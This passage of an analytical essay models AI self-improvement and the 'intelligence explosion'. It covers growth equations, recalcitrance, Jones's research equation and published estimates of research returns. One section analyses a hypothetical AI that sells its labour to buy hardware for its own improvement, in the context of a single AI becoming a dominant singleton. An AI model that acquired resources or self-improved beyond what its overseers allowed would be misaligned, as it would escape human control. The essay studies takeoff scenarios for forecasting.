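In the chess table, playing strength can rise without limit, but the chance of winning cannot pass 100%. These two measures are not similar in Ord's sense, and one measure can have a singularity without the other having one. Ord's main example is mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake.

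Suppose a system fails on 10% of its tasks, and its developers cut that rate by one percentage point a month. It averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine. After ten months it stops failing, and the average becomes infinite. The number of tasks per failure follows the p = 2 equation exactly, with a singularity at ten months, while reliability rises linearly from 90% to 100%.

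Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations describing a black hole became infinite at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the black hole's centre remained when they changed coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system has a constant 1% risk of a fatal mistake in each hour of work, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. At 0.1% the horizon is about 690 hours. At zero it is infinite, and the system is perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test. That system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. It wouldn't necessarily work faster, since the horizon measures task length, not working speed. A fitted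 50% horizon could also be infinite without perfect reliability, if a model succeeded 60% of the time at every task length.

Measuring efficiency can mislead in the same way. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would let current methods excel in areas where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. A system could therefore reach a singularity in efficiency and still be worse than humans at some kinds of thinking.

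### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

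OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts this figure at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. The changes look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. Pachocki argues that the measure is useful because it has stayed informative while successive benchmarks became too easy. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

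Comparing companies' scores is difficult because they use different test texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score.

A larger fault is that perplexity ignores everything after this first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit on AI development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures behind his objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026). GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.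 GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. A modeller who based A on loss would also have missed most of the progress that came from reinforcement learning.

Loss also has a floor, because no one can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 covered a quarter of the remaining distance. If it is 0.6, the fall covered nearly half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the floor. A modeller might allow for this by defining A as 1 divided by the distance to the floor, but A would then become infinite when the model predicts text as well as anything could, which is another coordinate singularity.

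### Whether one number can stand for intelligence

All of these measures face the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Ord notes that even researchers who accept the concept of intelligence disagree about what it refers to. François Chollet, for instance, defines it as efficiency at learning new skills, so a system with many skills could score poorly if it needed vast amounts of data to learn them.

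Even a simple average of skills depends on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose one system scores 80 on coding and 40 on designing experiments, and another scores 60 and 65. The second is ahead by 62.5 to 60 with equal weights, but the first is ahead by 68 to 61.5 if coding counts for 70%. Real systems are more uneven. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

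A modeller can narrow the question to how well AI systems do AI research, since the loop depends on that ability and hardly at all on skills such as making coffee. This helps estimate the speed of the loop but not what the resulting systems could do outside AI research, including anything dangerous. AI research also consists of many tasks, and an average across them can hide the one that delays the others.

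The efficiency modellers have a stronger reply. They assume an AI system that can already do the research as well as humans, hold its abilities fixed, and calculate only how many copies a given stock of chips can run, so their equations include no measure of intelligence. A developer that could also make the system smarter would do so only if that brought faster progress than efficiency work alone, so having the option can't lower the fastest rate of progress it could achieve. An efficiency model can therefore serve as the lower bound that Ord describes.

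The bound depends on the model's other assumptions. The real path can fall below the bound if the starting system can't do all of the research, or if the modeller underestimates how quickly ideas run out. The bound also applies to the best path open to a developer, who may choose a slower one. The model also can't predict when a million copies of a competent researcher would build something that no human researcher could.

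## What different effort and recalcitrance assumptions imply

After deciding what A measures, a modeller using dA/dt = E / R must still choose how effort (E) and recalcitrance (R) change as AI improves. Bostrom worked out two combinations in a box in *Superintelligence*, and later writers have worked out several others.

### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom divided effort into that of the AI system itself, the project that builds it and the rest of the world. Crossover is the point at which the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined. He expected outside effort also to rise before then, because a system near human level would attract researchers and money.

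In his first case, all the effort comes from the system, in proportion to its level, and recalcitrance is a constant, k:

dA/dt = A / k

The result is exponential growth. If k is one year, A reaches 100 times its starting level in 4.6 years. Bostrom thought k could be far shorter, and that in some scenarios A might double in seconds.

His second case has two stages. Before crossover, a constant outside effort, c, doubles A every 18 months. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if each point of A gets cheaper as A rises, so he set R = 1/A. At crossover the system's own effort equals c, and from then on

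dA/dt = (c + A) × A

The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and A becomes infinite 18 months after crossover. It passes 1,000 times its crossover level less than a day before that.

This is Moravec's 1999 equation in other symbols, and it comes with a handy rule. Let D be the doubling time that outside effort would achieve alone, and s the AI's current share of the total effort. The time left until the singularity is

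D × log2(1/s)

If D is 18 months, almost ten years remain when AI does 1% of the work, five years when it does 10%, and 18 months when it does half.

The countdown depends on the assumption that R keeps falling as 1/A. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might drop around the human level. For example, an AI that had just learned to read well could absorb a whole library within weeks, and a project that had proved itself could buy far more computers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter objected that a project would probably have used up such easy gains on its way to human level. The objection has held up for reading, at least, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do research. These gains also happen only once. Halving R once doubles the speed of progress from then on but doesn't change the growth exponent,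 and when effort is proportional to A, a singularity requires R to keep falling.

Bostrom's evidence for a continuing fall in recalcitrance was Moore's law. Ben Hoffman questioned this evidence in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, because the chip industry has put more and more resources into each generation. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production rises, so exponentially growing production would make costs fall exponentially without any change in recalcitrance. Hoffman cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, who found that production doubled faster than costs halved in a variety of industries. He concluded that the case for falling recalcitrance is ambiguous.

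### Reducing the two assumptions to one exponent

Suppose that E = A^a and R = A^b. Then

dA/dt = A^a / A^b = A^p, with p = a − b

The growth path depends only on the difference between a and b. A model in which smarter AI is disproportionately good at research (a = 2) but improvements get harder (b = 1) gives the same exponential path as Bostrom's first case (a = 1, b = 0).

The sign of b is easy to misread, because recalcitrance is the effort per point, while people usually think about the effort per doubling. Doubling from 100 takes 100 points and doubling from 200 takes 200, so the effort per doubling grows as A^(b + 1). If b is −1, every doubling takes the same effort. If b is −½, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, even though each point takes less. If b is 0, each doubling takes twice as much. Ideas can therefore be getting harder to find in the everyday sense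 while recalcitrance falls. (The idea-difficulty parameter, beta, follows the everyday sense, and equals b + 1 if parallel work doesn't overlap.)

To find how long a given gain takes, note that each small step dA takes a time of dA / A^p. Adding up the steps from 1 to X gives

T = (X^(1 − p) − 1) / (1 − p)

or ln X when p is 1. One unit of time is how long A would take to go from 1 to 2 if it kept its starting speed.

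| p | b, if a = 1 | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 million | Never |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 99 | 9,999 | Never |
| ½ | ½ | 4.3 | 18 | 198 | Never |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Never |
| 1.5 | −½ | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |

All six paths start at the same speed and would be hard to tell apart from early data. If one unit of time is a year, the first 10% gain takes 38 days when p is −1 and 33 days when p is 2. A hundredfold gain takes 5,000 years in the first case and less than one year in the second.

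The time needed for a finite gain changes gradually as p crosses 1. A hundredfold gain takes 5.8 time units when p is 0.9 and 3.7 when p is 1.1. Even for a millionfold gain, the times are 30 and 7.5. This supports Bostrom's remark that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose slightly. A steep rise would prevent one. With a = 1, increasing b from 0 to 1 lengthens the time for a hundredfold gain from 4.6 units to 99.

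### A grid of scenarios

Effort may come from a fixed group of people, a growing industry, or people and AI together, so it need not be a power of A. Recalcitrance may rise faster than any power of A, or become infinite at some level, which creates a ceiling. The grid below combines these possibilities. Each cell gives the eventual shape of the path and, except for the ceiling, the time from A = 1 to A = 100. Effort and recalcitrance both start at 1. In the second row, outside effort doubles every unit of time. In the third row, AI does 10% of the work at the start, so E = 0.9 + 0.1A.

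| Effort | Falling (R = 1/A) | Constant (R = 1) | Rising as a power (R = A) | Rising exponentially (R doubles every 10 points) | Hard ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential, 4.6 | Linear, 99 | Square root of time, 5,000 | Logarithmic, 13,800 | Levels off |
| Growing from outside | Double exponential, 2.1 | Exponential, 6.1 | Exponential at half the rate of effort, 11.8 | Linear, 13.2 | Levels off |
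| Human plus AI | Singularity, 2.5 | Exponential, 24 | Linear, 775 | Logarithmic, 1,510 | Levels off |
| Proportional to A | Singularity, 0.99 | Exponential, 4.6 | Linear, 99 | Logarithmic, 171 | Levels off |

The singularities appear only where recalcitrance falls *and* AI contributes to its own improvement. Kurzweil instead combined falling recalcitrance with exponentially growing outside effort, which gives a double exponential that reaches 100 quickly but is finite on every date.

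*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses the human-plus-AI row to argue against Bostrom. With constant recalcitrance, the row gives exponential growth, but if R rises linearly with A, the speed of improvement settles at a constant and there is no explosion. Bostrom did discuss rising recalcitrance in words, noting that developers tend to make the easiest improvements first, although Benthall wrote that he does not mention it. Bostrom's box of equations has no such case, and Benthall added it.

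The exponential cell in the same row could mislead an observer, because for most of the path its growth appears to be dying out. The percentage growth rate starts at 100% per unit of time and falls to 19% when A is 10 and 11% when A is 100. It never falls below 10%, so growth eventually becomes exponential. The rate falls because human effort is constant and adds a smaller percentage as A grows, while the AI's contribution is still small.

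In the R = A column, A reaches 100 in 11.8 units with growing outside effort and in 99 units when AI does all the work. Handing research over to AI therefore doesn't guarantee faster progress than an industry that doubles its effort every period. But that industry's effort would have to grow about 3,500-fold to get there, which a human workforce could not do.

Exponentially rising recalcitrance turns exponentially growing effort into linear progress. This assumption can be equivalent to a milder-sounding one on another scale. If R rises as a power of chess-playing strength, it rises exponentially with the Elo rating, because the rating is a logarithm of strength. Effort proportional to strength likewise becomes exponential in Elo. A modeller who switches to a logarithmic scale but keeps "effort proportional to A" has changed the assumption and will get a different prediction.

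Benthall argued for the ceiling case by analysing prediction, which he treated as a necessary part of intelligence. He modelled a system that starts with prior beliefs and updates them with data. The system can make this calculation more accurate until it is perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot improve its prior beliefs by calculation alone, and gathering data depends on the outside world. He concluded that recalcitrance becomes infinite at these limits and that purely algorithmic self-improvement is unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion.

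The conclusion depends on where the limits are, which Benthall did not estimate. Take the exponential path with E = A and multiply its speed by (1 − A/K), so that growth stops at K. If K is 1,000, A reaches 100 in 4.7 units, compared with 4.6 without a ceiling. If K is 101, it takes 9.2 units. A ceiling therefore hardly delays reaching the level that matters if it is well above that level. The argument about priors is also weaker for AI systems that build successors than for a single system that reflects on itself. A developer, human or AI, can use data to give the successor a better starting point by testing many designs and keeping the one that learns best.

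### Why past growth doesn't settle the matter

AI progress has been roughly exponential on several measures. Five of the grid's cells have exponential growth, including some where automation would lead to a singularity and others where it would lead to linear growth.

Suppose outside effort grows at a rate g and R = A^b, with b above −1. If A settles into growth at a steady rate h, the left side of dA/dt = E / R grows at h, and the right side at g − b × h. Setting them equal gives

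h = g / (b + 1)

If effort doubles every year and b is 1, A doubles every two years. If we know instead that A has doubled every year, and how quickly effort grew, we can calculate b. We can then use b to project the path of A after full automation, when effort becomes proportional to A. The table assumes that other inputs stop growing at that point.

| How often effort doubled in the past | b | p after automation | Time for the next hundredfold gain |
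|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | 2 | 1.4 years |
| Every two years | −½ | 1.5 | 2.6 years |
| Every year | 0 | 1 | 6.6 years |
| Every six months | 1 | 0 | 143 years |

The record of A is identical in all four rows. If human effort kept growing at its old rate, the next hundredfold gain would take 6.6 years in every row. Automation speeds it up almost fivefold in the first row and has no effect in the third. In the fourth, progress slows by a factor of more than 20, because self-improvement does not make up for the lost growth in outside effort. A real developer could keep adding chips and people alongside automation.

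The outcome therefore depends on whether A has grown faster than the effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. They find that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would place it above the third row. In their model, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. They list limited compute for experiments and the months needed for training among the main obstacles.

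The comparison requires a measure of effort as well as of A, and spending may be a poor measure of effort. *Superintelligence 6* looked at renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply in the early 1980s after the 1979 oil crisis. The measures of technical progress responded surprisingly little, and some were almost straight lines. Perhaps the money bought little extra research, or private research mattered more, or results came years later. In any of these cases, a modeller who used the funding as E would get the wrong value for b.

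Kendiukhov argued more generally that almost any link between the engineer's intelligence and the growth rate fits today's trend if one picks the right constant. He suggested watching what happens as AI takes over the work from human engineers. If AI begins to help before it matches them, the trend should bend early, and the shape of the bend would give some evidence about the link. In Bostrom's second case, ordinary noise could hide the bend at first, because AI that does 10% of the work raises the growth rate by only 11%. When AI does 50% of the work, the growth rate has doubled, but the singularity is then only one of the original doubling times away.

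### When the AI can buy what it needs

In the models so far, the AI spends all its effort on improving itself. Hoffman asked what happens if it can also earn money and buy hardware. He wanted to test the argument that self-improvement produces a singleton, a single agent that controls everything. That argument assumes that improving oneself in private is faster than trading with everyone else.

In his model, with the letters changed, the AI level depends on software, S, and hardware, H:

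A = S^m × H^n

The AI puts a share of its effort into writing better software for itself and sells the rest to buy hardware at a fixed price. A grows fastest when an extra hour of either activity brings the same gain. On a steady path, this happens when the software share is m / (m + n). With m = 0.6 and n = 0.3, the AI spends two-thirds of its effort on its software and a third on paid work.

Growth is slower than exponential if m + n is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and leads to a singularity if it is above 1. The growth exponent is p = 2 − 1/(m + n). A system with m = 0.6 and a fixed stock of hardware has p = ⅓, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. If the system can also buy hardware, with n = 0.6, p rises to 1.17 and the two activities together produce a singularity, though neither would alone.

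Kendiukhov gives a simpler example of the same effect, in which GDP and AI each grow in proportion to the product of the two. If either is held fixed, the other grows exponentially, but if both can grow, they reach infinity in finite time. A modeller who studies one feedback loop at a time can therefore underestimate the growth that the loops produce together.

The sum rule has to be used with care, as Hoffman's introductory example, A = ln(S × H), shows. The best split is half and half, just as for m = n = 1, so a sum of 2 would seem to imply a singularity. But the AI's effort is only the logarithm of its resources, so A rises roughly as the logarithm of time. Changing the scale used for A can change the shape of its growth without changing the best split.

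Hoffman also argued that rising wages or falling hardware prices leave the split unchanged, but this is only approximately right. If hardware keeps getting cheaper, the best mix keeps shifting towards hardware, so the AI has to put somewhat more than the usual share of its effort into buying it. The difference becomes negligible if the AI grows much faster than prices fall. A project that can borrow can instead pay for hardware with the loan and keep all of the AI's effort for software.

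Whether a singleton emerges depends as much on the relative sizes of m and n as on their sum. If n is large, the leading AI spends most of its effort earning money in the wider economy, and its progress depends on chips that rivals can buy too. If m is large and the project keeps its software secret, the model resembles the classic scenario in which one system pulls ahead. Selling licenses to the software would make a single winner unlikely.

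### A test for singularities

For a rule that is not a power of A, the exponent p no longer identifies a singularity, but the method behind the formula for T still works. Each small gain dA takes a time of (R/E) × dA. Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

T = the integral of R/E from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity at time T if the sum is finite, and none if it grows without limit. The test also requires that no level has zero effort or infinite recalcitrance, since progress would stop there.

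In terms of doublings, there is a singularity if infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, as they do on Solomonoff's path.

The test explains why Moravec's intermediate case has no singularity even though it is super-exponential. Ord applies it to a nearly identical equation:

dA/dt = A × log A

With natural logarithms and a start at A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each doubling is faster than the last, so growth is super-exponential, and A follows a double exponential. But the doubling times don't shrink quickly enough to put a limit on the total time, which is 6.9 units for 1,000 doublings and 13.8 for a million.

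Such a rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Total effort is then A × log A, which gives the equation if recalcitrance is constant. Ord concedes that the case is fragile, since a little duplicated work or depletion of ideas would make growth slower than exponential.

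An analyst who fitted a power law to this path would wrongly predict a singularity, because the measured exponent, 1 + 1/ln A, is above 1 at every level. It is 1.14 when A is 1,000 and 1.07 when A is a million. Jafari and colleagues use the integral to prove that a control policy rules out a singularity, but the test they propose for operators uses the measured exponent, so it could raise a false alarm here.

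No single formula separates growth that reaches a singularity from growth that doesn't. If we multiply A × log A by log(log A), there is still no singularity, and the same is true however many further nested logarithms we multiply by. But if we raise the last factor to any power above 1, the singularity returns. This distinction can make no practical difference. If A starts at 2 and dA/dt = A × (log A)^1.01, A becomes infinite after about 100 units of time. By then, A would already have roughly 10^43 digits under dA/dt = A × log A, which has no singularity.

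A finite delay also doesn't change the test's result. For example, the p = 2 path becomes infinite after 1 unit of time. If recalcitrance is 1,000 times higher while A is between 10 and 20, that stretch takes 50 units instead of 0.05, and the singularity still occurs, but after about 51 units. In practice, the obstacle would matter far more than the classification.

Two paths that become infinite at the same time can also give very different amounts of warning. Suppose recalcitrance falls so steeply that dA/dt = e^(A − 1). Starting from A = 1, this path becomes infinite after 1 unit of time, as the p = 2 path does. At time 0.99, A is 100 on the p = 2 path but only 5.6 on this one.

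### Which assumption changes the outcome most

In the grid, recalcitrance matters much more when AI supplies all the effort than when outside effort doubles every unit of time. With outside effort, the time to reach 100 ranges from 2.1 units for the mildest kind of recalcitrance to 13.2 for the steepest, a factor of about six, not counting the ceiling. With AI effort alone, it ranges from 0.99 to 171, a factor of about 170. Outside effort that grows exponentially eventually overcomes almost any increase in difficulty, but AI's own effort grows only if the improvements keep coming.

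Most other assumptions have a milder effect. Doubling R at every level doesn't change the shape of any growth curve. It doubles the time to reach 100 when effort is constant or comes partly or wholly from AI, and adds at most one unit of time when outside effort doubles every unit. If AI starts out doing 10% of the work instead of 100%, reaching 100 takes 2.5 times as long when recalcitrance falls, and 5 to 9 times as long when it is constant or rises. A ceiling determines where the process ends, but hardly affects its speed unless the ceiling is close.

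After full automation, changing b from −½ to ½ increases the time needed for a hundredfold gain in A from 1.8 units to 18, and changing it from −1 to 1 increases that time a hundredfold. An equal error in a, the exponent on effort, matters just as much, because the time depends only on the difference between a and b. Both exponents are hard to estimate in advance because, while people and money drive the research, growth in these outside inputs masks the exponents' effect. The most useful evidence is therefore how much more effort the latest doubling of A took than the one before it.

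## The research equation and the returns to research effort

A new doubling of A can take more effort than the last because the remaining ideas are harder to find, or because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Charles Jones's 1995 equation, on which most current models rely, treats these two causes separately. In the symbols used here it reads

dA/dt = c × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

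E is research effort and c sets the overall pace. The duplication parameter, lambda (λ), determines how strongly progress responds to more effort at one time. The idea-difficulty parameter, beta (β), determines how fast further percentage gains become harder to find. Their roles are easier to see in the percentage growth rate, g, which we get by dividing both sides by A:

g = c × E^λ / A^β

Doubling research effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β. Suppose λ is ½, β is 1 and A is growing by 10% a year. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the growth rate to about 14%. If the number of researchers stayed the same, the growth rate would fall to 5% once A had doubled.

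To keep growth steady while A doubles, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so this factor is 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore requires four times the effort if r is ½, twice the effort if r is 1, and 1.41 times the effort if r is 2.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues used a simpler form of the equation, in which growth equals the number of researchers times their research productivity. They found that research effort had risen substantially in a wide range of industries while research productivity had fallen sharply. In Jones's equation, this means β is above 0.

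### The threshold under full automation

Now let AI systems do all the research. If A measures how efficiently they run, a fixed stock of chips supports a workforce proportional to A, so E = k × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = c × k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This belongs to the A^p family, with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates, and the model has a finite-time singularity, when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. This is because each doubling of A now automatically doubles the workforce, while steady growth requires 2^(1/r) times the effort, which is less than double when r is above 1.

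Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and then 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If no work is duplicated, r is 0.63 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and 1.71 when it takes 1.5 times as many.

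Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. Steady progress in computing hardware, for example, has needed much more research over time. Yet Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that these figures may be somewhat too high. They also include spending on equipment, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

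When λ is 1, meaning that no work is duplicated, Jones's equation can be written as dA/dt = E / R, where recalcitrance R is proportional to A^(β − 1). Recalcitrance is then constant if β is 1 and falls as A rises if β is below 1, which is exactly when r is above 1. When λ is not 1, the effort needed to raise A by one point also depends on how many researchers are working at once, so recalcitrance has no single value at a given level of A.

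### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

For the fully automated model, Chan and colleagues averaged published estimates for three fields of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. They set the first doubling time to 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency.

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first five doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months. A tenfold increase in pace requires 8.5 doublings, which bring A to about 370 times its starting level. Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine doublings and added their lengths, which gave about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

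A shortcut makes this easy to check. Because g is proportional to A^(λ − β), and A itself grows at the rate g, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls along a straight line:

1/g(t) = 1/g(0) − (λ − β) × t

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, 1/g starts at 7.4 months and falls by 0.39 each month. It reaches a tenth of its starting value after 17.1 months, which confirms the result. The singularity occurs when it reaches zero, after 19.0 months. In this model, the pace is always ten times the original when 90% of the time to the singularity has passed, and a hundred times when 99% has passed.

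Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the date also depends on what "doubling time" means. The 4.5 months can be the actual length of the first doubling, as in the sum above, or the time A would take to double if growth stayed at its initial pace. Under the second definition, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, the tenfold pace arrives after 15.0 months and the singularity after 16.65 months.

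They also replaced smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a distribution of dates instead of a single date. If each discovery improves A by 10%, their formulas give an average date of 17 months with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each discovery doubles A, the average is 19 months with a standard deviation of 7 months. A field that depends on a few large breakthroughs is much harder to forecast than one that advances in small steps, even when both have the same r.

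Below the threshold, the same line slopes upwards. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48 to the progress of a chess program, which gives r = 0.83. With these values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, 1/g starts at 6.3 months and rises by 0.084 months each month, so each doubling takes 6% longer than the last. g takes 75 months to halve, and by then A has grown about 3,800-fold.

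### Whether lambda can be above 1

Because β is almost exactly 1 in Chan and colleagues' example, recalcitrance is nearly constant, and almost all of the acceleration comes from λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with the usual interpretation of λ as a measure of duplicated work, under which it cannot exceed 1. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1.

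The estimates behind the 1.40 come from human researchers, and studies of human research mostly find diminishing returns to adding research effort. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis that found the returns diminish fairly strongly. Researchers might still, in principle, help one another so much that a group achieves more than its members would separately. Solomonoff suggested this for machines that share all their information.

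Jones's equation also gives absurd results if we combine λ = 1.40 with the jump from thousands of researchers to at least millions that Chan and colleagues expect from full automation. A thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress 16,000-fold, and A would double every 12 minutes. Even with λ = ½, A would double about every four days. The 17-month calculation avoids this by starting at today's pace, as if automation had not enlarged the workforce. Forethought's ballpark guess is that the doubling time would drop from about six months to one or two. For a thousandfold larger workforce, that implies a λ of only about 0.2, unless something other than duplication holds the researchers back.

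The high estimates of λ are also very uncertain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues estimated a central value of 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. When effort and A both grow steadily, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. For example, if A doubles each time effort doubles, λ and β could both be 1.4 or both be 0.4. In the US productivity data that Bloom and colleagues used, inputs and outputs were so closely correlated that 67 years of observations provided only about as much information for separating λ from β as three observations would.

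The value of r is the part of the estimate that the data support best, so it makes more sense to keep it at 1.39 and lower λ and β together. Cutting λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would reduce r to 0.99 and eliminate the explosion. The table lowers both parameters with r fixed, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row. For comparison, it includes exponential growth, the chess values and a case with r = 0.7.

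| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Hundredfold gain in A | Tenfold pace | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 16 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 19 months | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 23 months | 44 months | 49 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 30 months | Never | Never |
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 106% | 35 months | Never | Never |
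| 1 | 1.43 | 0.70 | 135% | 81 months | Never | Never |

r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ − β, which the historical record barely constrains. With r fixed at 1.39, progress could reach the tenfold pace after 17 months or after 44. The time for a hundredfold gain varies less, so whether r is above or below the threshold matters less to someone who cares about when AI reaches a particular level.

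### How to estimate r from the past

The simplest method is the comparison of growth rates that gave b earlier, now allowing for duplicated work. If A and E both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth of E must equal β times the growth of A, so

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

Productivity in the US economy, measured as output from given amounts of labour and capital, rose by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research inputs rose by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own figure is about 0.32. If AI research were like research in the economy as a whole, progress would fade quickly after AI research was automated with a fixed stock of chips.

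The ratio r can mislead when growth isn't steady. If a young field improves by 10% in a year without adding any researchers, the formula gives an infinite r because inputs have not grown, even though the field may just be using up its easiest ideas.

Erdil and colleagues found a similar result for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, using data from 2013 to 2024. They measured efficiency by converting the developers' estimates of each new version's Elo gain into equivalent increases in computer speed, with about 99 points equal to one doubling. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio of the two growth rates is 2.4.

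They then fitted the full equation to 255 data points, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps such as the program's switch to neural networks in 2020. This gave r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With that r, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency. The simple method had overstated the effect of growth in testing because some of the gains would have happened anyway.

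Erdil and colleagues had less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software. For each field they had a single average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject. One data point cannot determine λ, β and the amount of random variation, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with the evidence. The starting range for r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37. The data narrowed this range a great deal, but a different starting range would have given somewhat different answers.

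Of these estimates, only the one for SAT solvers, programs that solve logical puzzles, has an interval entirely above 1, and it has the weakest basis. It uses a two-year doubling time that no one had measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred that figure from the traditional two-year doubling of Moore's law and a study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. They also counted papers' authors, and covered computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. The agreement with the earlier results is weaker support than it seems, because Ho worked on both studies and the method is largely the same.

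Forethought started from such estimates and adjusted them by judgement. Training efficiency omits improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, and it does not fully capture new abilities. Gains of different kinds multiply, so their returns add. For example, if one doubling of effort brings 1.4 doublings of training efficiency and 0.7 doublings from later improvements, the combined r is 2.1. Forethought thought each omission might raise r by up to a factor of two, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowered this range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where the stock of chips stops growing.

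As a rough check, Forethought also compared progress in algorithms in general with growth in US computing jobs and degrees. Algorithms improved by a median of 28% a year on large problems, while jobs and degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 4, which Forethought advises taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

Tadepalli provides the most recent estimate, for efficiency improvements alone, and it falls almost exactly on the threshold.

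| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
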